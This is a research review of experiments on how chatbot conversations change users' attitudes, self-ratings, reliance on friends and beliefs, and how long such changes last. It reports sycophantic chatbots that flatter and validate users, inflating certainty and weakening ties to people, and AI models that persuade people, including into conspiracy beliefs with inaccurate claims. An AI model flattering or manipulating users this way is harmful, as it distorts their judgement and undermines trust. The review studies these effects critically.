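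Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher, according to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025). Disagreeable chatbots made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the comparison group. These shifts are small, but they show that agreement alone can shift people's views, because the first two experiments included a comparison group that did not discuss politics. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would. Ordinary GPT-5.1 did raise people's confidence in the guessing game, so the effect of an unmodified chatbot probably depends on the model and the subject.

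In the third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, some chatbots offered facts and others only agreed or disagreed. Agreeable chatbots made attitudes more extreme than disagreeable ones did, but only when the chatbots offered facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the account by Batista and Griffiths, in which one-sided evidence persuades people even without flattery.

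After a brief political conversation with an agreeable chatbot, participants were also more inclined to see themselves as better than average in intelligence, empathy and other desirable traits, a tendency psychologists call self-enhancement. One-sided facts are unlikely to explain this result, because a chatbot that agrees with users about gun control gives them no information about their empathy. People may have been in a better mood, or they may have reasoned that having such sound opinions meant they were intelligent. A better mood should fade within hours, but a conclusion about oneself could build up over repeated conversations.

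### Three weeks with an agreeable AI

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether such effects build up. They randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, all using GPT-4o, or to no AI. The AI groups held 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters in which they were considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. The analysis covered 1,364 people.

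By the end, users of the agreeable AI did not rate themselves significantly more favourably against the average person than users of the neutral AI did (d = 0.06, p = .263). The effect and p-value imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.17 standard deviations, so a rise of 0.1 is possible but one of 0.2 is unlikely. When participants compared themselves with specific people in their lives, users of the agreeable AI rated themselves slightly higher, but not significantly so (d = 0.11, p = .080). Intellectual humility was nearly identical in the two groups (d = 0.01).

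This result deserves as much weight as the inflated self-ratings that Rathje and colleagues found after one conversation, because it comes from 12 conversations and self-enhancement was one of the primary outcomes chosen in advance. The simplest explanation for both results is that flattery briefly raises people's opinion of themselves and the effect doesn't build up over repeated conversations. But the topics also differed, and people may find it more flattering to be told that their politics are right than to have a plan to skip sleep approved. Attention from the neutral AI could also have raised self-ratings a little, which would hide part of the effect of flattery.

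Users of the agreeable AI were more certain of their perspective than users of the challenging AI, but not more certain than users of the neutral one. This again suggests that contradiction lowers certainty more than agreement raises it.

Users of the agreeable AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact than users of the neutral AI, rating it 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20, adjusted p = .022). Time spent with other people differed little between the two groups (d = −0.03). The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so the result needs replication. It is unclear whether the agreeable AI lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The group without AI can't be used to settle this, because its members answered only the first and last surveys and satisfaction was measured in between.

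Ibrahim and colleagues propose that an AI that understands people effortlessly raises the standard by which they judge friends and family. Users of the neutral AI felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. For users of the agreeable AI, the gap was only 0.13 points. This gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But a bad week with family would make someone feel both less understood by people and less satisfied with them, so the two measures would be correlated even if the AI had no effect.

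A shorter experiment supports the idea of a raised standard more directly. In it, 592 people had one conversation with an AI about a personal problem, then rated how they thought a talk about it with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had used an agreeable AI expected that being understood would take more effort (d = 0.18) than those who had used a neutral one. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

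Over the three weeks, people still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but the agreeable AI reduced this preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral AI (d = 0.19, adjusted p = .034). The difference appeared early and persisted, with little sign that it grew with use. The trial ended with the last survey, and nobody has checked whether the difference lasted once people no longer had the chatbot.

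### Whom people choose to confide in

A longer trial suggests that the topic of conversation matters too. For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to study 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a person.

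| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: before / after | Would choose a person: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% / 43.2% | 82.6% / 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% / 34.4% | 80.5% / 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% / 19.0% | 83.1% / 81.6% |

Personal conversations raised the share of participants who would choose AI by 12.8 percentage points and lowered the share who would choose a person by 8.8 points, compared with non-personal conversations. All participants used ChatGPT daily, so familiarity with it can't explain the difference. But the trial had no group without AI, and it measured whom people said they would choose, which may differ from whom they turn to when upset.

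Selective dropout is a more serious concern. The analysis included 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, because many left or missed daily tasks. Among those who remained, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI at the start, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about the same size, chance would produce a gap like this in only about one in a thousand trials. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have left the personal group more often. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, but the increase may apply mainly to people who were already open to confiding in a chatbot.

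Participants whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to choose AI afterwards. This correlation doesn't establish that validation caused the choice, because people who confide more also give a chatbot more feelings to validate.

Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people described an emotional experience for five minutes to either an AI or a stranger. They asked participants which they preferred, then assigned the partner at random. The AI got higher ratings than the stranger for empathy and enjoyment only from people who had wanted an AI, although its replies were equally empathetic to everyone.

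Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Most of the change from participants' initial preferences was among those assigned to a stranger, where the share choosing an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Among those assigned to the AI, the share barely changed, from about 68% to 70.1%. The researchers nevertheless conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again. The questions before and after were not quite the same, since the first was about a recent experience and the second about a future one. Still, people who talked to a stranger found them much less judgemental than they had expected, by 1.23 points, which would explain why many became more willing to confide in a person.

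### Can supportive feedback help?

*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that compliments and encouragement from an AI can raise users' self-efficacy in the short term and give them emotional support. If the praise is excessive and prolonged, the paper argues, this benefit is likely to turn into overconfidence and emotional dependency. This is a prediction rather than a measured effect. For people who underrate themselves, some extra confidence would be warranted.

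There is good evidence that people feel supported while talking to an agreeable chatbot. In an experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users rated an agreeable AI higher than a neutral one for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for recognizing their strengths (d = 0.73). In the three-week trial, people also felt better after conversations with the agreeable AI and found those conversations more helpful. When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to.

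There is much less evidence of benefits beyond the conversation. People who feel understood by others generally have better relationships and greater intellectual humility. But after three weeks, people who used the agreeable AI felt no more understood by others, and were no more intellectually humble, than people who used the neutral AI.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran month-long trials of AI that seeks a relationship with its users. They controlled this behaviour with steering vectors, which directly adjust a model's internal activity, and reported in 2025 that the effects depended on dose and exposure. Ibrahim and colleagues cite these trials as consistent with their own finding that an agreeable AI did not improve emotional well-being more than a neutral or challenging one.

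The most encouraging result comes from an experiment in which the AI neither praised people nor gave advice. *Generative AI-assisted self-visualization and self-concept clarity* (Guan, 2026) studied self-concept clarity, which is how clear, consistent and stable a person's beliefs about themselves are. Eighty Chinese adults described themselves in 80 to 150 words, and ChatGPT turned each description into a symbolic portrait that they looked at for a minute. Another 84 people did the same with a fictional person or neutral subject, and 82 only looked at an AI-made image. Everyone answered the same questions before the task, immediately afterwards and 48 to 72 hours later.

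Immediately after the task, clarity in the self-portrait group was 0.19 points higher on a seven-point scale than in the group that had portrayed something else, and 0.24 points higher than in the group that had only looked at an image. Two to three days later, both differences were 0.23 points, so the effect had not visibly faded. The effect was small, at 0.21 to 0.27 standard deviations.

Guan did not preregister the experiment. At follow-up, 95% of the self-portrait group remained, compared with only 83% and 85% of the other two groups, so uneven dropout could account for part of the lasting difference. Participants could also easily have guessed the hypothesis.

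Some of the benefit may come from writing. Another 82 people described themselves without seeing a portrait, and their average clarity rose by 0.07 points, compared with 0.19 in the self-portrait group. The groups are too small to measure this 0.12-point difference precisely. The portrait also mostly repeated what the person had told the AI, so, like an agreeable reply, it could make someone's picture of themselves clearer without making it more accurate.

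## How long do changes of belief last after a conversation with an AI?

When an AI changes people's beliefs, much of the change lasts for weeks, and in one experiment nearly all of it lasted two months. In the longest follow-up so far, at five to ten months, only about a seventh of a shift in political opinion remained. Researchers designed all of these conversations to change people's minds, so the results don't show how long the side effects of ordinary use last.

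In most of these conversations, the AI argued a case. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with each participant against a conspiracy theory they believed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), AI models argued for positions on British politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders on similar questions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot shifted people's moral judgements without telling them it was doing so.

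Two other conversations were about how people think about themselves. Mahjabin and Baten used one to encourage intellectual humility. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested a chatbot that helps people question painful beliefs about a breakup, such as "I was abandoned because I am not enough".

| Aim of the conversation | People | First measured effect | Follow-up | Share left |
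|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken a conspiracy belief | 748 | 16.8 points out of 100 | 2 months | Nearly all, or 76% on a pessimistic assumption |
| Change a political opinion (2025) | Part of a 29,560-person experiment | About 10 points out of 100 | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Change a political opinion (2026) | 2,782 at follow-up | 12.9 points out of 100 | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Increase intellectual humility | 400 | 0.187 points on a 7-point scale | 2 weeks | 102%, but a loss of about half is possible |
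| Reduce distress after a breakup | 254 | 5.4 points on a 16-question scale, after a week | About 36 days | 54% |
| Shift a moral judgement | 53 | 0.5 to 1.25 points on a 9-point scale | 2 weeks | Unclear |

The shares are not directly comparable because the delays differed and because the breakup study first measured distress a week after the conversation, when some of the effect could already have faded.

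### Conspiracy theories and political opinions

Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then gave both answers to an AI. In the first of two experiments, 60% of participants had a three-round conversation in which the AI argued against the theory, and the rest discussed a neutral topic with it. The conversations took about eight minutes on average. Belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second.

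Average belief did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and the follow-ups ten days and two months later. The 95% interval for the change over two months was −2.2 to 2.3 points. However, as the researchers describe it, this analysis tracked average belief across both groups, so it does not directly test whether the gap between them narrowed.

In a more informative check, the researchers assumed that the 14% of participants who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original belief. The effect was then 12.7 points, or 76% of the immediate effect. If dropout was similar in both groups, this implies an effect of about 14.8 points, or 88% of the immediate effect, among the people who answered. Some of the effect may therefore have faded, but most of it lasted.

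The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper, as Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports. In a news release for the journal's publisher, Meagan Phelan explains that the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and 748 people passed the screening for the first experiment, the only one with follow-ups. The corrected summary still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that there was an effect after two months. The figures of 16.8 and 12.7 points come from the original analysis, so the corrected values may differ somewhat.

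Changes in political opinion faded faster. In the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% of the effect of one conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month, as did 42% of the effect of another. The comparison covers only people who answered both surveys.

The 2026 study followed people for much longer. Participants had rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, then discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader. The humans included world-champion debaters and professional canvassers. A comparison group talked to an AI about a non-political topic. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again, and 2,782 of the 4,055 participants in the political experiments rated the same proposals, most of them about ten months after their conversation.

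Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but the AI's advantage over humans held when they adjusted for uneven dropout. An effect that lasts this long is also unlikely to come from people wanting to please the researchers.

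The AI's effect may have stayed detectable simply because it was larger to begin with. If the human persuaders had retained 14% of their effect, as the AI did, about 1.0 point would have remained, well within the interval of −1.1 to 1.9 points. The results therefore don't establish that people forget human arguments completely but remember an AI's.

### Does the effect fade at a steady rate?

The two political studies together suggest that it doesn't. Suppose an effect loses the same proportion every month, as in exponential decay. If 39% remains after one month, the midpoint of the 2025 results, then

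share remaining after t months = 0.39ᵗ

After two months, 15% of the effect would remain, and after ten months, about 0.008% (0.39¹⁰). An initial effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.001 points in ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9 points. Even if everyone had answered after only five months, the formula would predict about 0.1 points, which is below the lower end of their interval.

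One way to reconcile the two results is to assume that part of the change fades quickly and part of it stays. If 14% is permanent, the rest has to fall to 29% of its size in the first month to leave 39% in total:

share remaining after t months = 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.29ᵗ

The temporary part would then halve about every 17 days and be almost gone after four months. This would fit the earlier suggestion about writing assistants, that fresh arguments soon become less persuasive while conclusions persist.

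Two data points aren't enough to confirm this. A curve that keeps falling, but more and more slowly, such as 0.39 ÷ t^0.45, also gives 39% after one month and 14% after ten. By 20 months, though, the first formula predicts that 14% remains and the second about 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the effects in the 2026 study faded as quickly in the first month as those in the 2025 study. The 2025 figures come from GPT-4o alone, using eight different strategies, while the 2026 study used several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and had all of them argue with facts and evidence. If 82% of the newer effect had remained after a month, a steady rate of decay would explain the 14% at ten months. Researchers could settle this by measuring one group at several points, or by contacting different randomly chosen people after one, three and ten months.

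Very different changes in individuals could also produce an average of 14%. Everyone may have kept a seventh of their initial shift, or one person in seven may have kept all of it while the others returned to their old opinion.

### Moral judgements and the pull towards the middle

Teng, Zhong and colleagues present evidence that a five-minute conversation can immediately change moral judgements. They also conclude that the change lasts at least two weeks and grows stronger, but their data don't support the claim that it grew and don't settle how much of it lasted.

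The 53 participants in Hong Kong rated eight events from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one event, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change the rating. In the other four, it talked about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight events once more.

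The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, so it nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Regression to the mean also moves extreme ratings towards the middle. To separate the two effects, the researchers needed to compare ratings the chatbot had tried to change with equally extreme ratings that nobody had tried to change.

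Their main analysis instead combines all the ratings from the neutral conversations into one average, which started at about 5.4. If the high ratings fell and the low ones rose, the changes would cancel out and the average would stay flat, as it did.

A second measure, the persuasion index, has a similar flaw. For the persuasive chatbot, it counts any movement in the intended direction as positive. For the neutral chatbot, it counts every rise as positive and every fall as negative. Suppose a rating of 3 rises to 4 and a rating of 7 falls to 6 after both kinds of conversation. The index averages the proportional changes:

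persuasive chatbot: (1/3 + 1/7) ÷ 2 = 0.24

neutral chatbot: (1/3 − 1/7) ÷ 2 = 0.10

The persuasive chatbot would seem more than twice as influential, although the ratings had moved identically.

In a supplementary analysis, Teng and colleagues split the neutral conversations by whether the first rating was above or below 5. Immediately after the conversation, ratings moved significantly only where the chatbot argued for a change, and they moved in both directions. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect.

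Over the next two weeks, high ratings in the comparison condition fell too (p = .005), while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered did not change significantly. The gap between them therefore narrowed, and the difference between the two trends was significant (p = .033), although the researchers see the stability of the lowered ratings as proof that the persuasion lasted. Low ratings showed a similar but non-significant pattern in a much smaller group. The researchers do not report the decisive comparison, which would set the change from first to last rating in persuaded judgements against the change in equally extreme unpersuaded ones.

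The claim that the effect strengthened rests on larger standardised effect sizes at follow-up. The researchers directly compared ratings given straight after the conversation with those given two weeks later and found no significant difference in either direction (p > .999). In the larger analysis of all 47 people, ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell by 0.50 points immediately and were 0.67 points below their starting level after two weeks. Comparison ratings were down by 0.03 and 0.20 points at the same two times. The difference was 0.47 points both times, even with a comparison that understates regression to the mean.

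Teng and colleagues also suggest that AI persuasion may outlast ordinary social influence, because an earlier study found that conformity to other people's opinions lasts no more than three days. But their experiment had no human persuaders, and the earlier study used a different task, which may account for the difference. The political study compared human and AI persuasion directly, and its results are compatible with the effects of both fading at the same rate.

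### Recovering sooner from a breakup

The effect in the breakup trial shrank for a more encouraging reason. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné randomly assigned 254 adults in Britain and the United States to a chatbot session of about 20 minutes or to questionnaires only. The chatbot asked about the breakup and tried to identify a belief that was holding the person back. It then questioned the evidence for that belief and helped the person consider other explanations.

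After a week, distress had fallen by 5.4 points more in the chatbot group than in the comparison group. After about 36 days the advantage was 2.9 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 5.3. The chatbot users had not relapsed. Among people who answered both follow-ups, distress fell between the two by a further 1.5 points in the chatbot group and 2.6 points in the comparison group. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have helped people recover sooner without changing their eventual level of distress. If so, the session would have been useful even if the retention ratio fell towards zero, because people would have spent several weeks feeling better than they otherwise would have.

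The size of the benefit is doubtful for several reasons. The comparison group had no conversation, so the effect may come from simply talking about the breakup or from expecting to improve. People in the chatbot group also saw a "breakup recovery score" calculated from their distress. A third of participants missed the one-week survey. The comparison group improved by 3.7 points in that week even though the average breakup was almost 18 months old, which suggests that answering the questions a second time alone lowered distress scores. The one-month survey was exploratory and went only to people who had completed the first session.

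A lasting benefit from a single session would be unusual. Menzel and colleagues cite a study of 12 digital single-session programmes for depression. Nearly all of them helped immediately, but only two still had an effect after four weeks.

### What might make a change last

Psychologists have long thought that attitudes last longer when people have examined the arguments carefully. Mahjabin and Baten's humility experiment fits this idea. Their AI explained intellectual humility, asked participants to apply it to examples, and then had them invent situations in which it would help. It also asked questions about each answer. Mahjabin and Baten attribute the lasting effect to this gradual, personal reflection, and note that a five-week philosophy course and a week-long summer camp in earlier studies had failed to raise humility.

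However, the experiment had no group in which an AI simply explained why humility is useful, and such an explanation might have had an equally lasting effect. People who spent longer in the conversation did not gain more (p = .66), although time is a crude measure of how carefully someone thinks.

The political study also tests this idea. The AI sent replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, whereas the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues reason that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of objections, so its influence should have faded faster, but they did not observe this. The test is weak, though, because so little of either effect remained that a moderate difference in how fast they faded would be hard to detect.

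Menzel and colleagues discuss a more specific theory, memory reconsolidation, which holds that recalling a painful memory makes it briefly changeable and that a contradictory experience at that moment can rewrite it. The change should then last. If people have only reinterpreted the memory, the old feeling might return when they stop applying the new interpretation. The absence of a relapse fits reconsolidation, but people can also keep a new interpretation for a long time. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to offer the same conversation to some people soon after they recall the memory and to others after the period in which it can change has passed.

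The evidence that new information produces a large immediate change in belief is much stronger than the evidence that the change lasts. In the 2025 political experiments, telling the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. In the later study, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When researchers restricted it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Neither study tested whether people who received more facts kept more of their change in opinion.

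The type of question may help explain why changes in conspiracy beliefs and political opinions differ in how long they last. The AI relied on evidence in both cases, so information alone can't explain the difference. Someone who learns how engineers explain a building's collapse has an answer to the puzzle that made a conspiracy theory attractive, and may seldom hear that answer disputed. But after hearing a good case for a tax, a person will soon hear good arguments against it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their participants and in how closely the AI responded to each person's own reasons.

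False information can also persuade people. In the 2026 political study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants largely failed to notice which persuaders made more false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about them. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Arguments against the theories produced more of the very large changes, but the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth on average.

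In the same experiments, a later correction reversed the increase in belief. This is direct evidence that what people hear after a conversation affects how long its influence lasts. This effect also makes follow-up results harder to interpret, because a person whose opinion has returned to its old level after ten months may have forgotten the AI's arguments or encountered better ones.

Reminders could make a change of belief seem to last longer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand questioned participants after ten days, which may have reminded them of the conversation before the two-month survey. Participants might also have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. None of the studies tested this, but researchers could easily do so by sending the intermediate survey to a random half of the participants.

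The most important gap in the research is the effect of repeated conversations, because regular users talk to an AI many times. Participants in the political experiments of 2026 averaged about four conversations each, but within each experiment every conversation was on a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues name repetition as a question for future research. A second conversation on the same issue might restore a change in belief that had faded, or it might add little because the person has already heard the arguments. The three-week trial of agreeable chatbots described earlier found little sign that effects grew with use, but those chatbots approved of people's plans and did not argue for a particular belief.

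### Changing an opinion and changing what people do

Conversations with AI can change what people do, although even an opinion that lasts may not affect behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 participants, in which AI models encouraged people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants signed by entering their name and email address on a separate website. In the second experiment, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

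The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. These correlations compare versions of the conversation, not individuals, so people's opinions may still be related to what they sign. The correlations are also imprecise because there were so few versions to compare. The 95% interval for the first runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is possible.

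The results for individual strategies strengthen the evidence for this gap. Giving people facts about the issue changed their opinion of the petition the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others increased signing by 23.7 points. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did.

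A study that tracks only opinions could miss some of an AI's influence. Someone might sign a petition five minutes after a conversation and lose their enthusiasm by the next morning, but the signature remains. Conversely, a small, lasting change of opinion may never affect a decision.

Among these studies, only the 2026 comparison with professional canvassers tested whether a change in behaviour lasted. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Immediately after the conversation, those who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and again decided how much to give. The difference was now 1.4 pence, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 5.0, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

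If 14% of the AI's advantage had remained, as it did for political opinions, the difference would have been about 2 pence, well within that interval. The result therefore does not show that effects on behaviour fade faster than effects on opinion.

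## Do these effects appear and last in everyday use?

Studies of AI use outside the laboratory have found small changes in loneliness, confidence and medical decisions, and a few were still visible weeks or months later. It is rarely clear whether the people themselves had changed, because most were still using AI and, in several studies, many had dropped out by the end.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

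All 625 participants in the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3% of the topics in their conversations, so any effect on their social lives would be a side effect of practical use. Between May and July 2026, 306 of them gave up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 did so for one day.

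Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = .028). The 14-day group also reported seeing people in person more often (0.18) and having more social support (0.10), and the gap in daily social interactions grew over the two weeks. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state, general well-being or time spent working.

Zhao and colleagues think that AI assistants displace small everyday exchanges between people. Some participants had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would normally have asked an AI. But only 8% of the 14-day group's written answers mentioned turning to people instead, and 42% described little or no change in their social lives. Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, while the amount of daily use made no difference. This fits the idea that people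 gradually lose the habit of asking others, although early adopters probably differ from later ones in other ways.

Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations (p = .016). The effect had not necessarily grown, because the earlier figure averages several surveys during the 14 days, while this one comes from a single later survey of fewer people. The 95% intervals, calculated from the p-values, also overlap widely, at 0.01 to 0.19 for the earlier figure and 0.03 to 0.30 for the later one.

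The result also doesn't prove a lasting psychological change. The 14-day group still reported spending less time with AI, although the ChatGPT records showed no significant difference. If they were using it less, that may be why they were still less lonely, and the benefit could disappear once they returned to their old habits. Some may also have kept up a new routine, such as lunch with a colleague, which would be a change in their circumstances more than in their outlook.

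Dropout makes this result harder to trust, because 76% of the 14-day group answered the follow-up but only 66% of the one-day group did. If people who had enjoyed the break were especially willing to answer, the 14-day group would look less lonely than it was. The study's adjustment for missing answers might not fully remove this bias.

At follow-up, the 14-day group felt more competent than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations, although the two had not differed significantly at the end of the two weeks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some effects take longer to develop. People might also feel more capable because they managed two weeks without AI and earned $80 for it, regardless of how AI use normally affects their confidence.

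### Confidence from one day to the next

Li, Yang and Bao (2026), in *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning*, found a small link in the opposite direction, with students feeling more capable after using AI more. The researchers asked 260 Chinese design students to fill in a survey on the evening of each of 14 teaching days. Students rated statements such as "Today, I used generative AI to support my design learning tasks" and "Today, I believe I can complete my design learning tasks" from 1 to 7. They completed 98% of the surveys.

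Researchers can use daily data to separate two questions that a single survey mixes together. One is whether students who generally use AI more are also generally more confident (a between-person comparison). The other is whether the same student is more confident after using AI more than usual (a within-person comparison).

Comparing different people can give the opposite result from comparing the same person on different days. Suppose one student, Mei, averages 6 for AI use and 5 for confidence, while another, Jun, averages 2 and 3. The student who uses AI more is also more confident. But each of them might be half a point less confident after a day of unusually heavy use. A teacher who saw only the averages might tell Jun to use AI more, which would lower Jun's confidence.

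In the diaries, students who used AI more also tended to report higher self-efficacy (between-person correlation 0.32), but day-to-day changes in a student's AI use and self-efficacy were barely related on the same day (within-person correlation 0.04). Most of the link that a single survey would have found therefore reflects differences between students. When a student used AI one standard deviation more than usual, their self-efficacy on the next teaching day was on average 0.043 standard deviations higher (95% interval 0.006 to 0.077), or about 0.04 points on the seven-point scale. Self-efficacy may also affect AI use, since students used AI slightly more after a day of unusually high self-efficacy (0.059).

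The effect of a single day's AI use would fade fast, from 0.043 to 0.014 on the second day and 0.004 on the third, because AI use and self-efficacy both carried over only weakly from one day to the next (0.198 and 0.138). Even a student who used AI one standard deviation more every day would gain only about 0.05 in self-efficacy. However, the statistical model assumes that each student's usual level stays constant, so it could not detect a slow rise or decline over the term.

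The diaries don't show whether AI use and confidence affect each other, because both may depend on how far along a project is. Only 312 of the 1,100 students who completed the first questionnaire agreed to keep a diary. The link within individual students may be weaker among those who declined, although self-selection can't create such a link. Among those who took part, the link was stronger in students who had reported more everyday stress beforehand. These students also used AI more and were less confident overall.

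The small rise in self-efficacy may not contradict the laboratory studies in which creative self-efficacy fell after one session with AI, because the questions were different. The diary students rated their confidence in completing coursework for which they could still use AI, so they may have been rating what they could do with its help. Li and colleagues also did not distinguish students who pasted in AI output from those who compared and revised it, a difference that mattered a great deal in the writing experiments.

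### Following people for a year

Employees in *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* reported their dependence on AI separately from how much they used it. In June 2024, they rated statements such as "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence", and six months later they rated their self-efficacy at work. Those who were more dependent in June had lower self-efficacy in the later survey (a standardised coefficient of −0.38), after adjustment for age, type of job, earlier work engagement and amount of AI use. Among equally dependent people, those who used AI more had slightly higher self-efficacy (0.06). This fits the laboratory evidence that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it.

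But the researchers measured self-efficacy only once, so they cannot show that it fell. Employees who already doubted themselves may have come to depend on AI. The two questionnaires may also overlap, because someone who agrees with "I rely too much on AI" is partly expressing a low opinion of their own ability. The full year applies only to the finding on work engagement, which was also lower among people who had been more dependent.

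Dropout is a minor problem in this study. Of the 1,212 employees who answered the first survey, 1,108 (91%) were still taking part a year later, and those who left had been about as dependent on AI as those who stayed. Self-selection is a more serious problem, because people became dependent on AI for their own reasons.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) lost far more of their participants in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. The researchers recorded how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. None of these directly predicted well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and later chatbot use.

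The researchers did find small indirect links, of −0.02 to −0.03. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who used chatbots heavily at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human contact, the same explanation that Zhao and colleagues give for the fall in loneliness. But chatbot use, time with people and well-being were all measured at the second survey, so someone whose life got worse during the year may have withdrawn from friends and turned to a chatbot as a result.

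Almost 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, and roughly nine in ten of those still on it took part again. Most of those who dropped out may therefore have done so for reasons that had little to do with chatbots. But the people who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use than those who did not. The researchers corrected for these differences statistically, but no correction can show what happened to the heavy users who did not return.

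The sample was also limited to people who had used Character.AI for more than a month, and half had used it for more than a year. It therefore excluded people who quit within the first few weeks, and any change that typically happens in those weeks had already happened before the study began.

Only one of these year-long studies began with random assignment. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, went back to the 149 people who had completed a five-week experiment in 2024. Of these, 89 had talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day about social and emotional matters, while 60 had used AI as they normally would. A year later, 114 of the 149 answered a survey, and the two groups did not differ significantly on any of eight outcomes, including dependence on AI, loneliness and social connection.

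With 69 and 45 people left in the groups, this comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.54 standard deviations or more. It would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as the one in the deactivation experiment. The group that had talked to a chatbot every day was lonelier (p = .024 before correction for multiple tests), but one such result among eight is unremarkable. People with a mental-health condition were also less likely to return, so the follow-up may have missed some of the people the conversations affected most.

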